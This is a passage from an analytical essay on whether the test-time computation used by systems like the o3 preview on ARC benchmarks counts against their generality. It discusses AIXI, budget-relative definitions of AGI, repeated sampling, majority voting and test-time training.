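The argument holds only if nobody tells the system which of its attempts is correct. If a grader marked 1,024 attempts and the system submitted one that passed, the grader would have supplied up to 10 bits of information about the answer, because singling out one item from 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no decisions. A million attempts would allow about 20 bits. The system would then be using computation to collect data. Chollet's original rules for ARC limited this by allowing only three trials for each test grid, with no feedback except right or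 wrong. The forum commenter's correction that the o3 preview had to choose among its own attempts matters for the same reason.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a 2026 paper from Carnegie Mellon and New York University, argues that processing data can give observers with limited computation information that they could not have extracted themselves. This challenges the view in classical information theory that a deterministic transformation can't increase information. The paper introduces a measure called epiplexity for the structure that such an observer can learn from data. The measure excludes whatever the observer can't predict, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator, even if a short program produced it.

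The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, so by the classical measure factoring it adds no information. But a person who has only the product can't use the primes. After a year of computer time, that person may have them and be in the same position as someone who read them in a leaked file. Computation can therefore supply usable answers too, and the claim that only data can do so is too strong.

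The person who computed the primes still has a method that could work on another number of similar size, while the person with the leaked file can handle only one number. Generality is about the range of problems a system can handle, so this difference seems a better reason than the commenter's point about brains for treating computation more leniently than data. It also holds up against the objection from epiplexity. But relying on data isn't always suspect, since data can teach methods as well as answers, and people spend years in school learning both. A need for masses of examples suggests, but doesn't prove, that a system is retrieving answers. How far one resource can replace the other in practice is an empirical question.

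### An agent with unlimited computation

If computation never counts, generality may become too easy to achieve in theory. Chollet's formula blocks one simple shortcut, a program that only finds the shortest rule consistent with the examples. Such a program gets no credit because it does well only on tasks whose generalization difficulty is zero. An agent that keeps every consistent rule and weighs them against each other is harder to exclude.

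AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which claims to reduce the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions". AIXI takes actions and receives observations and rewards. It doesn't know what kind of environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives more weight to environments with shorter programs and adjusts the weights as observations come in. Before each action, it works through all possible future interactions and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter's later exposition, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, assumes unlimited computational resources from the start.

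Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the idea into a score for any agent. Shane Legg went on to co-found DeepMind. The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K is algorithmic complexity, which Chollet writes as H. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the weight is about one in a thousand at 10 bits and one in a million at 20. Deep Blue scores very low, and a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI has the highest possible score.

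Nobody can build AIXI, since K is uncomputable and the planning would be infeasible anyway. Still, anyone who thinks computation is irrelevant to generality seems to have to call AIXI perfectly general. A critic would find this absurd, because an agent that would never finish choosing its first move can't do anything. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) makes the related objection that Υ gives the same score to two agents that act identically, even if one needs infinitely more computation.

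Several definitions of intelligence mention limited resources, including Newell and Simon's and Wang's, but Legg and Hutter consider this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if computation is unavoidably limited, the limit constrains every agent anyway, so the definition needn't mention it, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They make the same objection to a proposed test that admits only problems solvable in polynomial time, because an agent that could sometimes solve harder ones would surely be more intelligent. They also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person, and say we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

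Legg and Hutter's Υ does reflect how quickly an agent learns from past data, because a slow learner collects less reward while it learns. They say that one might call a fast learner "data efficient". They regard efficient use of computation as a key goal of AI research but leave it out of the definition. Chollet rejects their single absolute scale and wants to measure AI against human tasks, but under his definition too, slow learning lowers intelligence and heavy computation doesn't.

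Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, and Chollet's formula treat built-in knowledge differently. A gigantic table of precomputed answers, like the one in Block's machine, would have a high Υ if it worked in enough environments. Legg and Hutter say that they "simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". In Chollet's formula the table would score close to zero, because it contains the solutions from the start and has nothing left to generalize to. If the worry about data is that it can supply a system with answers, Chollet's treatment is more consistent, because a programmer can supply them just as easily.

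The rat example shows that we don't rank minds by how little hardware they need for the same performance. This counts against penalising a system for using some fixed multiple of a person's computation. But the example compares two creatures whose brains could exist, so we can't use it to judge an agent that would need infinite computation.

The "superfluous" half of the dilemma also has a gap, because all real agents face limits but those limits differ. The o3 preview, for example, scored higher on the larger of its two compute budgets. A definition that never mentions budgets gives no way to choose between the two scores, unless the two settings count as different agents. Legg and Hutter could consistently treat them that way, though few people who ask whether o3 is general have that distinction in mind.

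Legg and Hutter's proposals for a practical test do include running time. They suggest replacing K with a measure that reflects both how long a program is and how long it takes to run. The programs concerned are the environments, so a slow environment would count as more complex, but the agent's own thinking time would still not count against it. In practice, thinking time can't be ignored entirely, because anyone who tests a real machine has to wait for it to act. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition needn't be easy to test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. Legg and Veness later worked on turning Υ into a usable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They say this is not straightforward because the measure is only asymptotically computable, meaning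 that a calculation can approach its value but not reach it exactly.

Other writers deny that unlimited computation would make AIXI perfectly general. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) points out that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if it uses the same reference machine as the measure of intelligence, and quotes an earlier conclusion that this "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI". Legg and Hutter had acknowledged that the choice of machine can change how agents rank, but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple.

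If the critics are right, an agent with infinite computation can still do badly because it starts from unhelpful assumptions. That would favour the view that priors and experience matter, rather than computation.

Chollet would also refuse to call AIXI perfectly general, because he thinks no system is general in an absolute sense. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. They handle puzzles about shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. For Chollet, generality is always a matter of degree within some range of tasks, and someone has to choose the range. AIXI would then be the best agent for one weighting of environments, and few people would choose that weighting to measure how a system copes with human problems.

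*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by universal AI's inventors, Hutter and Legg, describes universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. It also estimates conservatively that, if recent trends continue, the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. The o3 preview's bill would become trivial, but AIXI would still be impossible to run.

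Someone who counts only data and experience can say that AIXI would be general if it existed, and that this has no bearing on machines that do exist. But a real system has shown only what it can do with the computation it used. With another thousandfold increase in computation, the o3 preview might have solved more puzzles or kept failing the same ones, and nobody has tested this. So even someone who doesn't count computation against a system needs to know how much it used before saying which problems it can solve.

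## The case for stating generality at a given budget

Another way to handle the dispute is to include a budget in the claim. On this view, nobody can say whether a system is general without specifying how much time, money or computation it may use.

Suppose that testers give two systems the same varied set of tasks. System A solves 60% of them at $1 a task and 62% at $1,000. System B solves 20% at $1 and 95% at $1,000. If each score rises by equal steps for every tenfold increase in spending, the results look like this:

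| Budget per task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 60% | 20% |
| $10 | 61% | 45% |
| $100 | 61% | 70% |
| $1,000 | 62% | 95% |

A is ahead below about $44 a task and B is ahead above it, so which system is more general depends on the budget. If one system led at every level of spending, the comparison would not need to specify a budget.

A single score also doesn't show what more money buys. Raising the budget from $1 to $1,000 per task costs an extra $99,900 over a hundred tasks for either system. That buys two more solved tasks with A, at about $50,000 each, and 75 more with B, at about $1,300 each. Most of A's failures are on problems that it can't solve by working longer, at least within this range, so it probably lacks some knowledge or skill that they require. Most of B's failures at $1 come from stopping too early.

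Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this view into a formal definition. Majumdar writes the claim that a system is an AGI as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ gives the probability of meeting each task, Π scores the system's performance, and B is the budget. The budget has separate limits for computation, memory, samples, clock time and calls to outside tools. Majumdar argues that "A is general" is not a stable claim without a budget, because its truth can change with the scale of computation.

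Majumdar proves that generality is relative to the mix of tasks. The proof takes one task that a system does well and another that it does badly, and sets the pass mark between the two scores. The system passes if the test contains only the first task and fails if it contains only the second. The same reasoning applies to budgets. With a pass mark of 90%, system B is broad enough at $1,000 a task but not at $1.

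Majumdar also requires that a system able to do two tasks separately can do them combined, and that the resources it needs grow only at a "sub-explosive" rate, such as a polynomial one. This resembles the critics' argument about exploding resource use, but a polynomial limit is too loose to exclude blind search. If guessing complete solutions takes 1,024 tries on each of two tasks, it takes 1,024 squared on the combined task, and squaring is polynomial growth. A rule that limited the combined task to a small multiple of the resources used on the separate ones would exclude blind search.

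### Generality as distinct from capability

A curve of score against spending shows how many tasks a system solves but not which ones. System B's 20% at $1 could be the easiest fifth of the tasks or a mix of easy and hard ones. In 2021 the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure that distinguishes these cases. They reasoned that an agent with limited resources must fail at some level of difficulty, so generality can't mean solving everything. They call an agent fully general if it solves every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it. An agent's capability is how far up the difficulty scale it gets.

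Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that an agent solves. Then

capability Ψ = the area under the curve ψ(h)

spread = √(Ψ × (2D − Ψ))

generality = 1 / spread

where D is the average difficulty of the agent's successes, with each level of difficulty counted equally. Three imaginary agents show how this works on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10:

| Agent | Capability | D | Spread | Generality |
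|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything below 5 and nothing above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half the problems at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves nothing below 5 and everything above | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All three would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of problems at each level, though only the first is general in this sense.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used the measure to compare 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles in which the solver completes a series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of the kind they were built for but failed easy series of other kinds.

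If a larger budget lets a system solve harder problems while it still solves the easy ones, its capability rises but its generality need not change. On this measure, failing easy problems is therefore a sign of narrowness, but using a lot of compute is not. The o3 preview would be rated less general because of the very easy puzzles it failed, regardless of how much compute it used on them.

How general a system appears depends heavily on the scale of difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, a type of decision tree was the most general on one scale and a support vector machine was the most general on another. A scale based on what people find hard would make a machine with different strengths look narrow.

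### How definitions of AGI treat resources

Few well-known definitions of AGI state a budget. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This sets no limit on cost, unless "outperform" includes being cheaper. An employer might well read it that way, since a system that does a $5 job for $1,000 hasn't outperformed anyone commercially.

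"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, ranks systems against people who have the relevant skill. A "Competent AGI" must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert AGI" must reach the 90th percentile. The paper doesn't specify how long the system or the adults may take, although a skilled adult's result after an hour can differ greatly from the same person's after a week.

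Two principles in "Levels of AGI" point to different answers on whether cost should count. The paper says a system should count as an AGI if it has the potential to do the tasks, whether or not anyone deploys it, which suggests ignoring cost. But it also says tests should approximate deployed rather than idealized performance. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" in theory and perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most users can't write prompts that get the best out of it. By the same reasoning, a system that needs $1,000 a task might be an Expert in theory but rate lower for anyone who can't pay that much.

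*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that no system with finite resources could meet the DeepMind definition, because the definition concerns performance on a wide range of tasks rather than the ability to adapt to them. The paper recommends measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This measure takes a resource into account, but evaluators would still have to choose whether to measure speed in hours, examples or computation.

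*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities, including speed, worth ten points each. GPT-5 scored 57 points in total and 3 for speed, the same speed score as GPT-4. Since only a full 100 points signifies AGI, a system that was perfect at everything else but failed every speed test would fall short at 90.

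But the speed tests cover only simple operations, such as finding the largest number in a list or responding to a signal. A system that did these quickly but took a month on an unfamiliar puzzle could still get all ten points. Time also doesn't rise in proportion to computation, because a developer can run many attempts at once. The o3 preview's 172-fold increase in computation made each puzzle take only about 11 times as long. Hendrycks and colleagues leave affordability to a separate concept, "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks more effectively and more cheaply than people.

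*A Definition of AGI* describes "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. One example is feeding a model an enormous amount of text with each request because it can't form lasting memories. According to the paper, this is inefficient, takes a lot of computation, and would fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. The heavy computation in this example is a symptom of the missing memory, which is what counts against generality.

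Of these definitions, only ARC Prize's makes efficiency a general condition, with the phrase "as efficiently as a human can". The phrase doesn't specify which resource must be used efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing ARC Prize's benchmark of small games without instructions, lists data, time, computation and risk as candidates, then uses the number of moves a player makes to represent them all. Majumdar would also object to the human standard, because people differ in ability, education and tools, and being human doesn't imply a fixed budget.

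Less prominent papers disagree just as widely. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to gain and use skills in any domain "given sufficient time and information", which leaves the budget open. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) argues that intelligence is inseparable from finite energy, time and memory. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an index of a system's worst results "under fixed resources". Fixing the resources makes a comparison fair, but the ranking of systems A and B would still depend on the budget chosen.

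The cost of running AI systems has played little part in some of the 2026 arguments about whether AGI has already arrived. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and his coauthors, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, reject a claim in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, because they consider current systems unreliable and poor at transferring skills to new situations. They would presumably reject it even if the systems were free to run.

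GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games at a total cost of about $19,000, but ARC Prize said in September 2026 that it was not claiming that the model is AGI. Its reason was that the benchmark is narrow, since the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. It did not cite the cost, even though its definition of AGI includes efficiency.

### What happens when the price falls

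Suppose a definition requires a general system to solve 90% of varied tasks for at most $10 each, because a person would charge about that much. On the curve above, system B needs about $630 a task to reach 90%. If its provider cut prices by a factor of 65, B would become general without any change in its output, and it would stop being general when the discount ended. Because the limit is based on human wages, B could also count as general in a high-wage country such as Switzerland but not in India.

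These results are hard to accept if generality is a fact about the system. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) avoids them by completely separating generality from cost and speed. It says a generally intelligent system could still be too expensive to run or too slow to deploy, and calls economic measures "orthogonal to cognitive generality".

The price-cut argument works well against a definition that contains a fixed dollar limit, but less well against a claim that merely states the budget. "B solved 90% of the tasks for $630 each at last month's prices" is still true after the cut. More people can now afford that performance, but B's abilities haven't changed.

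Measuring budgets in physical units would remove the provider's pricing from the comparison. If B needs a certain number of FLOPs to reach 90%, a discount doesn't change that number. Energy is another possible unit, with the advantage that brains use it too. *Can machines think efficiently?* (2025) proposes accounting for energy use in Turing's test, so that the judge can ask only a limited number of questions before the energy runs out.

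Comparing a machine's energy use with a person's requires deciding what to count. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also estimated that the energy their brains used, assuming 20 watts, would cost 0.067 cents a game at electricity prices. The human budget is about 19,000 times larger when measured by pay than by brain energy.

The second figure also leaves out the energy the brain used before the test. *Can machines think efficiently?* holds that the energy used for an answer includes the energy used to maintain the knowledge behind it. At a constant 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, roughly a million times what it uses on one game. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accepts comparisons of energy efficiency only if they specify what they include and how they count energy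 use.

Hardware progress brings the original problem back. A new chip can do the same operations with less electricity, so under an energy limit B could become general when its provider replaced the machines in a data centre. A new chip wouldn't affect a count of FLOPs, but someone still has to choose the limit. If the limit is whatever people can afford, each generation of chips raises it, and B again becomes general without changing. A limit based on the brain's computation wouldn't change as chips improve, but setting it requires an estimate of how much the brain computes.

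Someone who states generality at a budget can accept that the affordable budget changes, because the choice of budget depends on who is asking and why. An employer deciding whether to replace staff would set the budget near what staff are paid for the same work, and system B is narrow at that level. A government worried about what a hostile state could do with B might allow $1,000 a task or more, which is enough for B to do almost everything on the list.

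## Whether the extra computation is blind search

The critics' objection to brute force applies only if the search is blind, so what matters is whether anything guides the extra computation.

Random guessing would solve almost none of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A 30-by-30 grid has 900 cells, each of which can be any of ten colours, so there are 10⁹⁰⁰ possible outputs. Even a 3-by-3 grid has a billion. Any system that scores well above zero must therefore narrow the possibilities, though some of the narrowing is easy because many puzzles leave most of the input grid unchanged. The narrowing can come from a programmer, the model's training or the puzzle's own examples, and what we can infer about the system depends on the source.

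### Enumerating programs

The early successes on ARC-AGI-1 came from searching for a rule instead of guessing the output grid directly. A programmer defines a small set of grid operations, such as rotating the grid or keeping only the largest object, and a computer searches their combinations for one that fits the examples. This method needs no trained model, but a person must supply the insight beforehand by choosing the operations. With 100 operations, there are a million three-step programs and a trillion six-step ones, so the method soon fails as the rules get more complicated.

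According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), the winner of the 2020 contest solved 20% of the private puzzles in this way. All of that year's entries together solved 49%. The best single entry of this type, by Agnis Liukis, later reached 40%.

These searches were cheap. The 2024 contest gave each entry 12 hours on one graphics processor for 100 puzzles, computing time that Chollet and colleagues value at about $10. The o3 preview's low setting cost hundreds of times as much per puzzle. Since the blindest successful method on the benchmark was also one of the cheapest, high cost is poor evidence that a search is blind.

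ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist enumeration. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the 2020 winner's program fell from 17% on ARC-AGI-1 to 1.6% on the new benchmark. But the released o3 also fell, from 53% to 3% at its medium setting, so the drop doesn't distinguish enumeration from reasoning. The later recovery of reasoning models is more informative. Vahdati and colleagues recorded 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think by early 2026.

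### Programs proposed by a language model

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replaced the fixed list of operations with a language model. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he describes showing GPT-4o each puzzle as an image and as text, and asking it to reason about the rule and write a Python program that implements it. GPT-4o did this about 5,000 times per puzzle. Greenblatt's software ran the programs on the example grids, picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o their outputs and asked it to repair them, which added about 3,000 programs. The software then chose the answer by taking a vote among the outputs of the programs that reproduced all the examples.

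The method solved 50% of 100 public puzzles. ARC Prize reported that a version with 2,048 programs per puzzle scored 43%. GPT-4o answering directly had scored 5% on the semi-private set. Each time the number of programs doubled, the score rose by about 3 percentage points.

ARC Prize pointed out that any brute-force search produces a similar curve, and that people don't solve the puzzles by generating thousands of candidates. Greenblatt had already argued that the search was more than brute force. Picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would not work, so GPT-4o's programs must already have been close to the right one. Greenblatt concluded that GPT-4o does some learning from the examples it is given, though much less competently than a person.

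Greenblatt estimated that without repairs, which revised failed programs based on how they went wrong, the best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50%, about twelve times as many as the full method used. This is evidence that the search was not blind, because a blind search would not benefit from information about earlier failures.

Greenblatt also did part of the narrowing. He spent six days on the prompts and the text versions of the grids, and with the crudest prompt and no repairs, the estimate rises to 1.5 million programs. He decided how to approach this type of puzzle, and GPT-4o carried out his plan. The 43% result is evidence that GPT-4o could adapt to new puzzles within that plan, but not that it could have come up with the plan itself.

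Chollet and colleagues noted that searches guided by a language model did not decisively beat enumeration, since both scored in the 40% range. But enumeration relied on operations chosen for grid puzzles, whereas GPT-4o wrote in an ordinary programming language that it could also use for other work.

### What repeated sampling can add

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is right is

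1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001 and k = 1,024, this is about 64%. The table shows the chance for the o3 preview's two sample counts:

| Chance per sample (p) | At least one right in 6 | At least one right in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 6% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.6% | 64% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0006% | 0.1% |

A thousand samples can make a rare success likely, but they hardly help a model whose chance of success on each sample is one in a million. A random guess at a 30-by-30 grid with ten possible values per cell has a 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ chance of being right. Identifying the correct grid takes about 2,990 yes-or-no decisions, and choosing among 1,024 samples provides only ten. The rest have to come from the model's knowledge and the puzzle's examples.

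*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from a range of models and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

Repeated sampling didn't help where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. The Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues suspect saw too little code in training, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. On competition mathematics, a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) reached 57% coverage, up from 0.27% with one attempt. But many answers in mathematics are short numbers, so a model could guess some of them correctly in 10,000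 attempts.

Coverage translates into solved problems only if something can identify the correct sample. A proof checker does this reliably. Tests for programs are less reliable, because a wrong program can pass them. Suppose a weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and a wrong one that passes the tests 5% of the time. However many programs it writes, only about two-thirds of those that pass will be correct, so picking one that passes will succeed less often than a single attempt by a model that is right 80% of the time.

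In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found on two programming benchmarks that weaker models produced more programs that passed the basic tests but failed more thorough ones. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free.

The example grids in an ARC puzzle are an imperfect checker of this kind, because a program can fit all of them and still fail on the test grid. But they come with the puzzle, and people check candidate solutions against them too, so a system that does the same gets no outside help.

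### Choosing by majority vote

Without a checker, a system can submit its most common answer. This works only if that answer is right, which depends on p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and on how the errors are distributed.

Suppose a model gets one problem right 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time. In 1,024 samples, the right answer appears about 410 times and the most common wrong answer at most about 51 times. A vote that picks the most common answer is practically certain to be right, although most of the samples are wrong. On another problem, the model is right 10% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. The right answer now appears about 102 times and the wrong one about 307 times, so the vote has almost no chance of being right, compared with 10% for a single sample. More samples make the mistake more certain,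 even though a perfect checker would have found the right answer within the first few dozen.

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) sampled 256 answers from a small Llama model for each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one answer was right on 88% of the problems, but choosing the most common answer gave the right one on only 45%, and that accuracy had nearly stopped improving after 64 samples. The model was right more than half the time on 20% of the problems. On the other problems where the most common answer was right, it won because the wrong answers were scattered.

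Larger samples do not close the gap. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples with another Llama model, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best method of choosing an answer without a checker improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. More varied candidates may help more than extra votes. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports diminishing returns from drawing more final programs and recommends exploring more widely before that step.

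Voting works fairly well on grid puzzles because there are so many possible wrong answers that careless errors seldom match. It fails when the model misreads a puzzle the same way each time. A successful vote shows that the model produces the right answer more often than any other, which is much stronger evidence than a single success in a thousand attempts.

### Whether a weaker model can match a stronger one

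Reasoning models are usually made by training an ordinary language model, called the base model, further with reinforcement learning. If the base model can reach the same answers with more attempts, the training has mainly made the search more efficient.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base models and their trained versions equal numbers of samples. The trained models solved more problems with one sample, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 samples.

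Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 that it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound throughout, so those answers were not just luck. The comparison still becomes less informative as the number of samples grows. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that with unlimited samples it measures only whether the chance of success is above zero. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using between 2 and 32 samples, because with more, flawed reasoning is more likely to reach a right answer by chance.

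Within that range, base models don't always catch up. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a small Qwen base model with its trained version on 120 problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics exam. The base model solved 10% with one attempt and 30% with 16. The trained version solved 19% with one attempt and 40% with 16. So the base model did better with 16 attempts than the trained version did with one, provided that someone could recognise the right answer, but it did worse when both had 16.

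Other results suggest that training can do more than make a model likelier to find answers it could already reach. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 samples. Yet a much longer training run raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper partly attributes to modest improvements in reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved and suggests that training mostly improves selection on problems the base model can already solve, but may add new behaviour near the limit of what that model can do.

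The change in p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, is already important for judging a search. A model with p = 0.001 needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of success, while one with p = 0.1 needs seven. Both can reach the answer, but the second model's search is much better directed.

### Long chains of reasoning

A long chain of reasoning can contain many small attempts, each building on the last. Correcting wrong steps avoids the explosion in computation that comes from guessing complete solutions, but unlike repeated sampling, it requires the model to detect its own errors before there is a final answer to check.

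Adding words does not produce this ability. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model wrote answers twice as long as the base model's and used the word "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3. Inserting such words into the base model's reasoning by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit. Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the text and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two models' preferred next tokens differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement on single attempts. The extra length helped only when it came with good choices at a few important points.

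Longer reasoning does not always help. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) made AI agents keep working on search, programming, reasoning and tool-use tasks until they had used up a set budget. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, though in some cases it fell from the start. Agents lost correct answers they had found on shorter runs. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that extra computation could help small models beat larger ones, but that it worsened results on tests of perception alone. If a model misreads a picture, longer reasoning may not correct the mistake.

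A high token count also doesn't prove that the model needed the tokens. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version set to reason at length, used 138,000. The paper notes that such settings lead to longer reasoning even when a puzzle doesn't require it.

### Training on the puzzle itself

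Some systems use their test-time compute to change the model. In test-time training, the system turns a puzzle's few examples into a small training set, updates the model's weights by training on it, answers the puzzle, and discards the changes before the next puzzle.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, built the training set by hiding one example at a time and having the model predict its output from the others. They rotated and flipped the grids and swapped colours to make more exercises, up to 250 per puzzle. Training on these exercises raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 80 puzzles from 5% to 29%. Without the rotations and other changes, the model solved 16 fewer puzzles. A larger model reached 53% on the full public evaluation set.

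This method bases each adjustment on the errors the model has just made, so the examples guide the whole process. It doesn't work through a list of candidate rules. Its developers did contribute some knowledge. They knew that rotating a puzzle usually preserves its rule, and they had already trained the model on similar artificial puzzles.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses no earlier training. Chollet and colleagues explain that it starts with a randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes, looking for the shortest description of the grids. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles without examples from other puzzles or branching search. Twenty minutes is a long time for an easy puzzle, but nearly all of the computation goes into learning a new rule from two or three examples, which counts toward intelligence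 under Chollet's definition.

### How blind the o3 preview's search was

OpenAI did not explain how the o3 preview worked. ARC Prize speculated that the model searched through possible chains of reasoning, with another model judging which were promising. ARC Prize added that these judgements could go wrong on unfamiliar problems, because nobody can run a rule written in ordinary language the way Greenblatt ran Python programs.

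The published scores nevertheless limit how blind the search can have been. Bay and Yearick prove that coverage cannot exceed 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the average chance of success per sample. At its low setting, the o3 preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle. If those were independent attempts and the system submitted one of their answers, s must have been at least 21%, even with a perfect method of choosing. With GPT-4o's 5% as s, six samples could have scored at most about 26%. The o3 preview therefore did not find most of its answers by making huge numbers of unlikely guesses. The other thousand or so samples at the high setting added only 11.8 points.

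This calculation treats each attempt as a unit, but an attempt ran to about 56,000 tokens and may have included a good deal of trial and error. Even so, the model had to abandon its own bad approaches without anyone telling it which ones were bad.

Chollet's statement in ARC Prize's report that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results" may not be about test-time compute, since the next sentence is about training bigger models on more data. If it is, it needs some qualification, because Chollet and colleagues had also estimated that a method like Greenblatt's could reach 85% by generating, testing and repairing about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. Extending Greenblatt's curve gives a similar figure. At 3 points per doubling, going from 43% to 85% takes 14 doublings from 2,048 programs, or about 34 million, if the trend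 holds that far. More test-time compute might therefore have brought a GPT-4 model to o3's level in principle, but it would have taken tens of thousands of times as many attempts as o3 made. That comparison is imperfect, because o3's attempts were long and o3 had trained on 300 of the public puzzles.

A search is evidence of generalization to the extent that the system itself narrows the possibilities and picks the answer, using only what the problem provides. Test-time training can meet this standard. So can long chains of reasoning in which the system corrects its own errors, and voting among the system's answers, if the vote favours the right one on new problems. Greenblatt's method meets it in part. Enumeration in a hand-made language mostly shows the skill of the person who designed the language. One success in 10,000 attempts shows little if an outside grader has to identify it, or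 if the answer is short enough to guess.

By this standard, the o3 preview's result was evidence of generalization, and most of its heaviest spending was irrelevant to that conclusion. Consistent with this, Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the 390-fold fall in cost between the o3 preview and GPT-5.2 to running fewer attempts in parallel.

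## Whether computation and data can replace each other

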